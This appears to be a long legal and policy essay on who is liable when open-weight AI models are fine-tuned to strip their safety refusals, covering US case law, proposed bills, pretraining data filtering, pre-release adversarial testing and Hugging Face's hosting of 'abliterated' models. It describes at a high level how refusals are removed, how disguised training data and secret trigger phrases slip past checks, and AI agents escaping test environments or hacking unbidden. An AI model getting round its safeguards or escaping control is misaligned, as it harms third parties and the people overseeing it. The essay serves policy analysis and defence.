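Even if the developer was careless, courts may treat the subscriber's later choice to commit a crime as a superseding cause, which frees those who acted earlier from liability. The second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by scholars and judges, makes an exception where the likelihood of that crime is part of what made the earlier conduct careless.

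US courts have sometimes held a party responsible for harm that someone else directly caused, and sometimes not. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's supreme court upheld a verdict against a radio station because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. The station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to shooting victims over how they marketed and distributed handguns, reasoning that too many steps separated the makers from the shootings.

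A developer that publishes weights resembles the gun makers more than the radio station, since it doesn't encourage the dangerous conduct and often forbids it. It would probably win a lawsuit brought by the victim of a single poisoning. It is more likely to be held liable under the Restatement's exception if its own tests showed that a copy without safeguards could help someone make a biological weapon, because the likelihood of misuse would then be the reason not to publish.

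### When someone removes the guard from a machine

American product liability law, like the EU's, usually requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The Restatement (Second) of Torts also requires that the product reach the user without "substantial change". Manufacturers have relied on this requirement for decades in cases about factory machines whose owners removed the safety guards.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's leading case on altered products, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the maker was not responsible for the altered machine, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. Cutting the gate is close to what a fine-tuner does in stripping a model's safeguards, so under that rule an original developer whose model's refusals worked at release would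 have a strong defence.

The same court later limited the rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a case about a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, it allowed a claim that the maker had deliberately designed the machine for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder, it accepted that a maker may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. New Jersey's supreme court had already gone further in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), holding that a maker can be liable for a design that fails to allow for a foreseeable alteration.

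A neighbour's lawyer would compare open weights to the detachable guard, because the developer published the model in a form that anyone can edit. The developer would reply that it built in refusals and that removing them takes deliberate work. The outcome could easily depend on which state's law applies.

A warning would make little difference in the poisoning case, because the app firm wanted a model with fewer refusals. It would matter more to the maker of the school chatbot, who weakened its refusals by accident. A developer that knew of the danger and didn't mention it could face a reasonable claim for failure to warn.

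The neighbour must first persuade the court that the model is a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The EU's new directive settles this for software, but no American statute does so nationally. *AI as a Product*, a guide from the University of Illinois Chicago's law library, describes courts as beginning to treat AI systems as products. It cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the developer was liable, and the developer ran the chatbot itself, so no third party could be blamed for altering it.

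Defendants may also claim that a model's answers are constitutionally protected speech. That argument failed for the publisher of a manual for contract killers in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Such intent would be hard to prove against a company that trained its model to refuse such help.

Strict product liability generally applies only to people in the business of supplying products. The app firm is in that business, but a programmer who shares models for free probably isn't, so the neighbour could sue him only for negligence.

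### Treating AI development like blasting

Some activities are so dangerous that the law imposes strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful and their equipment was sound. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argues that training frontier models should be treated this way, as blasting and hazardous waste disposal are. He cites the third Restatement of Torts, which applies strict liability to an uncommon activity that carries "a foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. He argues that frontier training meets both conditions, because few companies do it and nobody knows how to make the resulting systems reliably safe. He concedes that courts may be reluctant to put software in this category.

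Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits a model that behaves unpredictably better than one that a criminal misuses. The Restatement's test concerns the danger that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting can crack the house next door even then, but a stripped model becomes a weapon because at least one person, the criminal using it, does not take reasonable care. A court could hold that human misuse is one of the hazards of publishing powerful weights, but that would extend the doctrine, so supporters of strict liability have a reason to seek a statute.

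### The ARCH Act and released weights

The Future of Life Institute has drafted the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, as a template for state legislators. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Frontier developers would pay for catastrophic harm from their models whether or not they were at fault.

The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It would give the neighbour nothing for a single poisoning. But deaths and injuries can add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. If copies stripped of their safeguards helped with a hundred unrelated fatal poisonings in a year, the victims' families could argue that the deaths together met the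 threshold. The developer would reply that copies altered by strangers are no longer models it "developed or controlled".

To count as a frontier developer under the bill, a company must have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP and must develop, maintain or control a frontier model. But the bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities, with no compute threshold. A company that once trained a very large model could therefore be liable for a smaller open-weight model capable of causing a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the bill more narrowly, as covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

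Section 5(d) makes a developer that releases open weights liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the weights, or from any model derived from them, within five years of the release. Because fine-tuners have been removing refusals publicly since 2023, a developer would struggle to argue that the programmer's work was unforeseeable. It would have a better chance of arguing that the particular disaster was unforeseeable, for instance because the attackers used the model in a way no expert had thought possible.

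The clause covers harm that happens within five years of the weights' publication, and victims then have six years from discovering their injury to sue. If a company published weights on January 1, 2028, and a copy stripped of its safeguards contributed to an attack in December 2032, victims could sue until the end of 2038, or later if they discovered their injuries later. The clause would not cover an attack in February 2033.

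A victim of that later attack might rely on Section 5(b) instead, which makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, with no time limit and no mention of foreseeability. The bill also counts the developer of a base model as part of the "chain of development" behind a fine-tuned one. The developer would answer that the specific clause on released weights overrides the general one. That seems the better reading, since the five-year limit would otherwise have no effect, but the drafters should have made it explicit.

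Only frontier developers can be liable under the bill. Section 6 exempts businesses that deploy a model, build products on it or host it, as long as they are not under common control with its developer. It also exempts universities, end users and everyone else in the chain who is not a frontier developer, including a small fine-tuner like the programmer. The exemption applies only to this bill, so a victim could still sue the app firm for negligence, and the person who carried out the attack would remain liable under ordinary law.

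If several frontier developers contributed, each is liable for the whole loss and can recover a share from the others based on how much of the harm each caused. The bill gives the original developer no such right against the programmer or the app firm. So the developer would usually bear the whole cost of a catastrophe that all three made possible, unless other state law let it recover some of it. The developer also couldn't protect itself by contract, because any clause requiring a smaller company to reimburse a frontier developer would be void.

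The group defends strict liability partly by arguing that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few companies keep the evidence private. This argument is persuasive for closed models but less so for open ones, which a victim's expert can download and test, though the developer's training choices and internal test results would still be hidden.

### A product liability bill that expects safeguards to fail

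The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second template for state law, covers much smaller harms. It treats frontier models as products, their developers as manufacturers, and harmful outputs as part of the product. The mushroom-guide argument would therefore fail, and the neighbour could sue over a single poisoning.

The bill also covers more companies than the ARCH Act. It counts a business as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, while the ARCH Act requires both. A model counts as a frontier model under the bill if it can work across at least two kinds of mental task and could cause a death, among other harms, when running without meaningful human control. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 might meet that standard, though they are far below the computing threshold. The programmer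 might also be a frontier developer, since he develops and controls his altered copy.

Section 5(b) moves responsibility to a modifier who makes a "substantial alteration". The original developer has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that such an alteration occurred and was the proximate cause of the harm.

1. The programmer materially changed the model's behaviour or risk profile. This is easy to prove by comparing the two versions.
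2. The change was not reasonably foreseeable when the developer released or last updated the model. Here the developer runs into Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments and everything published since.
3. The change was the proximate cause of the poisoning. This is arguable, although the app firm and the subscriber also contributed.

The developer has to establish all three, so it would lose at the second step. The definition also excludes routine fine-tuning and any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Removing refusals from published weights is a clear example of such a change.

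A developer of open weights would therefore rarely escape liability on the grounds that someone had stripped its model's safeguards. It might escape if the modifier had trained the model on secret laboratory data that gave it dangerous knowledge the original lacked, or if the developer had tested its safeguards thoroughly against fine-tuning and someone then defeated them with a new technique. Unlike the EU's directive, this bill gives a developer no reason to prefer ignorance, since the test includes what the developer should have known.

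The developer of a closed model would have the same difficulty if a customer used the developer's fine-tuning service to remove the model's safeguards. Screening training files would not make the change unforeseeable, but it could help the developer show that the product was reasonably safe.

Even when a developer remains the manufacturer, the neighbour has to prove that the model was defective. Section 7 directs courts to consider whether refusals and filters were "reasonably robust" against several kinds of attack, including the removal of safety training through fine-tuning. They must also consider whether the developer tested for this before releasing weights and whether it documented the remaining risks for downstream companies. If the developer fails to keep records of its tests and incidents for six years, a court may assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable.

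It is unclear how courts would rule if no refusal training survives fine-tuning. A court could decide that refusals are not reasonably robust if fine-tuning on ten examples removes them, and so treat almost every capable open-weight model as defective. Or it could decide that nobody can reasonably expect a level of robustness that no developer can provide. The bill requires courts to consider the state of the art, but following it does not by itself prevent a finding of defect. The bill leaves judges to decide, case by case, whether a developer may publish a powerful model whose refusals anyone can remove.

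Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be liable for the full loss. Suppose the neighbour's damages are $2 million, and a court assigns 50 per cent to the original developer, 30 per cent to the app firm and 20 per cent to the programmer. The neighbour can collect all $2 million from the developer, which can then claim $600,000 from the firm and $400,000 from the programmer. If the firm goes bankrupt or nobody can find the programmer, the developer bears the unpaid share.

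The bill would also apply to models already in circulation, because it covers any harm after it takes effect, "regardless of when the frontier AI model at issue was developed or released". A company that published weights in 2024 could not withdraw them, so this part of the bill would compensate victims without making those releases any safer. A legislature could reasonably limit the new rules to later releases.

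### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) takes a different approach to modifiers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would let individuals, classes of people and attorneys general sue over harm from AI systems of any size. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, still listed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

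A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous. The first two depend on a failure to take reasonable care. For a design claim, the person suing would generally have to identify a reasonable alternative design. For an open-weight model, that design might be the same model trained without detailed material on poisons.

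A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" becomes liable as if it were the developer. The change must be deliberate, must alter the product's purpose, function, design or intended use, and must not have been "authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" when the product left its control. This last condition defeats the rule's apparent purpose for stripped models, because developers reasonably anticipate that somebody will remove the refusals. The removal would therefore often not count as a substantial modification, and the person who did it would not become liable by that route.

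The neighbour could try two other arguments. First, a deployer is also liable as a developer if it intentionally misuses the system, contrary to its intended use, and so causes the harm. Second, the bill defines a developer to include anyone who "designs" a system for others to use, and it counts fine-tuning as part of design. That makes the programmer a developer himself, so he owes reasonable care. The second argument is probably the neighbour's best against him, although it makes the separate test for substantial modification largely redundant.

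The original developer would get little protection. The bill's exemption for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification" covers only the strict liability claim, so the victim could still argue that the developer was careless or failed to warn. A developer that didn't specify an intended use would be in an even weaker position, because courts would infer one from its market and manner of distribution. If it had posted editable weights with no restrictions, a court might well infer that it intended people to modify them.

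Section 302 would help the neighbour most. The deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account. An American firm that built its chatbot on a stripped Chinese model would have to pay the neighbour first, then pursue a pseudonymous programmer or a company in Beijing. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering an AI system there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block those that did not.

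| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Template for states | Template for states | Federal bill |
| Smallest harm covered | A catastrophe | Harm to one person | Harm to one person, including financial loss or emotional distress |
| Effect of a foreseeable removal of refusals | Original developer liable for five years | Original developer remains the manufacturer | Not a "substantial modification" |
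| Can a victim sue the app firm under it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for suing | Six years from discovery | The state's usual deadline | Four years from discovery |

### California's AB 316

California has enacted a narrower rule, AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. Under the law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It would therefore apply to the programmer as well as to the developer and the app firm.

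AB 316's ban on blaming the AI would rarely decide a case about a stripped model. The original developer would blame the programmer and the poisoner rather than the AI, and AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law would matter more if the app firm sold an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) and the agent broke into a computer that nobody had told it to attack. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills contain a similar ban.

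### The SAFE AI Act and the bills about escaped agents

Agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 prompted several proposals in Congress. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan followed with the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

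The SAFE AI Act would mainly regulate frontier models before release, but it also covers liability. Its three sponsors published an outline on November 19. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions civil penalties, which go to the government, but not compensation for victims. Representative Don Beyer added that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

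On that description, deliberate misuse of a stripped copy probably isn't covered. The subscriber asked for instructions on poisoning and the model gave them, which neither the subscriber nor the programmer would call unintended. The neighbour could argue that the original developer's intention should decide the matter, and that the developer had trained the model to refuse. But it is hard to describe a written answer as a model taking an "action against" someone. The subscriber who asked how to hurt himself has another problem, because he was a user of the chatbot and not a third party.

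The rule could still cover accidental harm caused by a stripped agent. Suppose the app firm uses one to look for security flaws in its own network, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's network. Nobody intended that, and the supplier is a third party. Whether the original developer has to pay depends on whether the altered copy still counts as its model. Jacob Robinson, a critic of the draft, argues that the liability would extend to later fine-tuned versions. If he is right, an open-weight developer would be liable for accidents involving copies it had never seen, even though it might owe nothing when a criminal used one to cause harm deliberately.

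That would be an odd result for safety policy, since a developer can foresee deliberate misuse of stripped models at least as easily as accidents involving them. It makes more sense as a response to the escaped agents of 2026.

### Would liability end open releases?

Developers of open weights could object that these rules would make publication too risky. Unlike the seller of a closed model, a company that gives away weights cannot raise its prices to cover claims or withdraw the model after an incident. If it might have to pay for whatever strangers do with the model over the next five years, its lawyers would probably advise it not to publish. Researchers would lose models they can inspect, and small firms would lose models they can adapt and run on their own computers.

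Weil answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause. If a model is worth more to society than it costs, building it should still be profitable. If developers don't pay, other people bear the risk for them. In the poisoning case, the neighbour pays the hospital because the programmer is anonymous, the subscriber has no money and the app firm is bankrupt. Weil accepts that stricter rules may substantially inhibit open-source development, but thinks this is justified for models that could cause enormous damage in the wrong hands.

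His economic argument works less well for open weights than for closed models, because the developer of an open model gives away most of its value. Suppose a release would bring $500 million of benefits, of which the developer would capture $20 million, and cause $100 million of expected harm. Society would gain $400 million, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $80 million, so it would keep the weights private. Without liability, the same developer would release them even if the expected harm were $600 million and society lost $100 million. Both liability and its absence can therefore lead to the wrong decision, and which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the model is.

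This favours the ARCH Act's high threshold over the product liability bill's low one. The ARCH Act would not expose a developer to liability if its model could not help to cause a catastrophe, and most of the benefits of open release come from such models. The product liability bill would let every victim of an individual crime sue the original developer. Some would lose because they could not prove a defect, but the cost of defending the claims might discourage developers from releasing models. For these smaller harms, it seems fairer to hold the firm that sold an unfiltered chatbot liable first, as the AI LEAD Act does when the developer is out of reach. That would also stop American firms from avoiding liability by choosing foreign models.

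Weil acknowledges that high damages are limited by what a developer can pay. A developer worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion, so the threat of compensation alone gives it too little reason for care. Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. He would also require developers of hazardous models to buy insurance, with minimum coverage that rises with the danger, so that a cautious insurer has a say before release. An insurer covering an open-weight model would have to price the risk of years of misuse without usage logs, and would have good reason to demand tests on a copy with the refusals already removed.

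## What original developers and hosting sites can prevent

A legal duty to prevent harm is useful only if whoever owes it can act effectively. The original developer of an open-weight model can do the most to prevent harm before it publishes the weights, and afterwards it has little more than its licence terms to rely on. A site that hosts altered copies can take them down, but the law rarely requires it to.

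### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals mostly gives people access to knowledge the model already has, so a developer can try to leave that knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how much text about potentially dangerous biology the researchers had removed from the training data.

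The researchers used an AI model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. In the stricter version of the filter, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the lighter version, they used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back those it classed as harmless. This cut the share removed at that stage to about 5 per cent. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

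The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. They noticed that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than guessing in a harder format that didn't show them the choices. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

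The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the other safeguards but did not restore any of the missing knowledge. Filtering would therefore also help people like the maker of the school chatbot, who might accidentally weaken a model's refusals but would not teach it about pathogens.

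Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, are less optimistic about the same result. They estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100. They also experimented on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning, which cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

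Computing is therefore a weak barrier, and protection depends mainly on how hard the right data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test they used and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make. They suggest that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. That would stop the programmer in the poisoning case, who spent an afternoon on a few hundred examples, but might not stop a well-funded group with its own biologists.

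Anyone who reversed the filtering would still be far below the EU's one-third threshold, because the 305 million tokens were about 0.06 per cent of the original training text.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone else supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer to a question, the filtered ones answered well. An app company that connects such a model to a search engine could restore some of what the developer left out. The added danger may be limited, since a person who can find the passage can also read it, but a model could still save that person a lot of work.

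According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data has produced durable safeguards when developers removed material on an entire field of science or engineering, but not when they targeted toxic language, willingness to help with harmful requests or narrow scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction between broad domains and narrower behaviours. It is unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where both rely on much the same knowledge.

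This makes filtering a poor way to prevent the poisoning case. Facts about household poisons appear in medical, gardening and crime writing, and a model trained without that writing would be less useful to a parent whose child had swallowed something. Filtering would help the subscriber in distress even less, because she needed a model that would respond with care.

Light filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. Casper and colleagues complain that developers rarely publish how much they remove, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt works and another fails. If a law simply required developers to filter their data,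 they would probably filter lightly, so it would be better for the law to require a measured result.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but argues that it is the safer option while safeguards added later remain weak. It suggests that a closed developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the unfiltered one. A company that publishes weights could similarly release only the filtered version and keep the unfiltered one on its own servers.

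### Training refusals to withstand fine-tuning

Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove. The inventors of such methods often report that the refusals withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But in a March 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues put the best independently confirmed result at several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that current defences can still be defeated.

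Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently burdensome. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

No open-weight developer could therefore meet the robustness standards in the EU's code of practice or the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill if those standards required refusals to survive a determined modifier. A more modest standard would require refusals to survive ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. Developers could test for this before release, and the standard would address the accidental damage that small firms are least equipped to notice. But it would also be hard to meet, because the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after training failed even under harmless fine-tuning.

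### Testing a stripped copy before release

A developer that can't make a model's refusals last can still test what the model will do without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own methods.

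OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. The company then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking challenges. It kept these altered copies private.

One of the biology tests required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered copy scored above 20 per cent, the rough baseline for human experts.

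The altered copy's results on other tests were less alarming. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, and by a single point. It did roughly match o3 on a separate set of tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

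The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Neither version could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints, and most of the failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two findings that contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that an attacker could not fine-tune the model to reach the High level, even with the company's own training methods. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly increase the biological capabilities of open models, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

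The second question, whether a model adds risk beyond what earlier releases already pose, is a weaker basis for a decision. If each developer compares its model only with the last one someone else released, small increases in risk can add up to a level nobody would have approved at the start. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well. They also acknowledge that their training data was limited and that they did not try restoring the biology text OpenAI had filtered out, so a real attacker might get further than they did.

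The method was sound, but the reassuring result dates from 2025. A year later, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building a browser attack, and the same kind of test on a model like that could well give its developer a reason not to publish it.

Few developers have followed OpenAI in adversarially fine-tuning an open-weight model before release. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so. Zhipu, which published GLM-5.3, later helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* under its international name, Z.AI. The framework recommends stricter limits for open releases than for closed ones, because safeguards can offset some of the risk from a closed model but not from an open one. It is voluntary and was published after people had already downloaded GLM-5.3.

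Many small developers could not afford a full test on the scale of OpenAI's. Removing the refusals and repeating the usual tests costs far less, but would reveal most of what matters about a model that already contains dangerous knowledge. A law could require this cheaper test from all developers and the full test only from companies with the most capable models.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest giving a small group access first, or offering the model through a fine-tuning service, so that developers can see how people misuse it while they can still keep the weights private.

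### What a fine-tuning service can stop

OpenAI and Microsoft promise to check the models that customers fine-tune on their services, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures. Neither company guarantees that a fine-tuned model will refuse harmful requests as reliably as the original.

Each check has a known weakness. Screening training data fails when harmful examples look innocent, as they did in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, and Casper and colleagues still list detecting disguised data as an unsolved problem. Testing the finished model can reveal damage that nobody could see in the data, but it can miss behaviour that appears only when a user enters a secret phrase. Monitoring may catch that behaviour in use, though perhaps after the customer has got what they wanted.

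Closing the customer's account is the most effective measure because it would cut off all the app firm's subscribers at once. The programmer might open another account under a false name, so the service also needs to check who its customers are.

OpenAI has decided to end new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, which removes this risk from its own platform. Some of its customers will presumably fine-tune open-weight models instead, and nobody screens the data used for that.

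### What licences forbid

Some open-weight licences prohibit what the programmer did. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 bans violent and criminal uses, as well as deliberate removal of the model's safety measures. Google's terms for Gemma 3 forbid attempts to bypass safety filters and require anyone who distributes an altered copy to pass the restrictions on to the next user.

Other popular models have almost no restrictions. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use or change, so Perplexity needed no special permission to release R1 1776. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence and added a brief usage policy that requires people to obey the law.

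No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's safeguards, although stripped copies of Llama and Gemma have circulated openly for years. The closest public example is a copyright complaint that Meta sent to GitHub, a code-sharing site, in March 2023 about a program that helped people download leaked weights of the first Llama model. Meta was trying to control who could have the model, not to stop people from removing its safeguards.

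One likely reason is that a developer would first have to identify the person behind a pseudonym, and then prove a loss that is hard to put into money. Another is that copyright may not help, because a training process sets the weights and many legal systems protect only what a human author has created. Without copyright, the licence is just a contract with whoever accepted it. The app firm, which got the model from the programmer's page, could say that it never agreed to Meta's terms.

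Licence bans can still have some effect. A large company with a legal department will usually avoid a model if using it would breach the licence, and a hosting site may take a complaint more seriously if the developer can cite a specific clause. But a developer whose licence restricts modification may lose the EU's exemption for open models.

### Stripped models on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a common term for a model whose refusals someone has edited out. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the count in November in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, for the AI newsletter Transformer. The count equals about 0.2 per cent of the 3.27 million public models on the site in late November. It leaves out stripped models without such tags and may include some that still refuse more than their uploaders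 claim.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the largest open models need substantial computing and expertise to fine-tune and run. A hosting site removes part of that obstacle, because one competent person can strip a model and thousands of others can download the result. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing stripped models freely on a mass scale is different.

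Hugging Face's rules do not clearly prohibit stripped models. ConductAtlas' archived copy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers every question can write malware, but its maker may not have designed it for that. Another clause, which ConductAtlas labels as applying to Australian users, requires users to reduce the risk that an upload could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.

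In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3, that were marketed as "unrestricted" or "abliterated". A different uploader said a GLM-5.3 derivative was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested its ability to produce ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed the first model and left the others.

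Hugging Face seems to have acted on the label. That rule can work for obvious cases, but an uploader can avoid it by choosing a blander name. The company has also intervened over what a model does. In 2022 it disabled the features that made a chatbot fine-tuned on 4chan posts easy to use, then blocked access to it.

Much of the detection depends on visitors reporting models. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that they can do so through a menu on the model's page, which opens a public discussion. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* raised a related problem in July 2025. A Hugging Face spokeswoman replied that staff were always working to identify rule-breaking content and asked people to report it, but she did not respond to a question about whether the company searched for such models itself.

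Checking every model would be difficult, but malware is easier to detect than missing safeguards. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher scanned every public model on the site in November and found five carrying hidden malware, including two advertised as "uncensored". People had downloaded the five 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. A scanner can find malware by inspecting a file, but someone has to run a model to test whether it refuses dangerous requests, which takes far more computing across millions of models. The 6,500 tagged models can be found with a simple search instead.

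Models removed from one site also tend to reappear on others. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitated real people after pressure from payment companies. Its users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Removal still makes a model harder for casual users to find, and that may matter more than the fact that a few experts will keep copies.

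Stokel-Walker considers the question more urgent now that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has moved to buy Hugging Face. A much richer owner could pay for better moderation and would have more to lose from a scandal or lawsuit. But Nvidia profits when people run open models on its chips, so it has a reason to keep the site's catalogue large.

### Security testing and other legitimate uses

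A blanket ban on stripped models would affect people who use them for good reasons. A company's security staff may need a model that will write a working attack on their own system, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Safety researchers need stripped copies to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Woodward is concerned about mass distribution but accepts that unrestricted models are effective tools for professionals investigating vulnerabilities (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

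People disagree about how common such uses are. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published figures to confirm it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, would like ways to customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

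Sites that host models could borrow rules from other sites. GitHub, for example, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns that are causing harm, but makes an exception if the content also had a legitimate purpose before the abuse began. The exception protects security researchers, but if model hosts adopted it, almost every language model stripped of its safeguards would stay online.

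Controlled access seems a better compromise. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require people to accept conditions before downloading a model, and one of the stripped GLM-5.3 copies required this, but ticking a box does little by itself. Checking the identity of anyone who downloads the most capable stripped models would delay a security firm by a few minutes and give an anonymous criminal a reason to look elsewhere. The checks would hardly be worth the trouble for a small model that contains no especially dangerous information.

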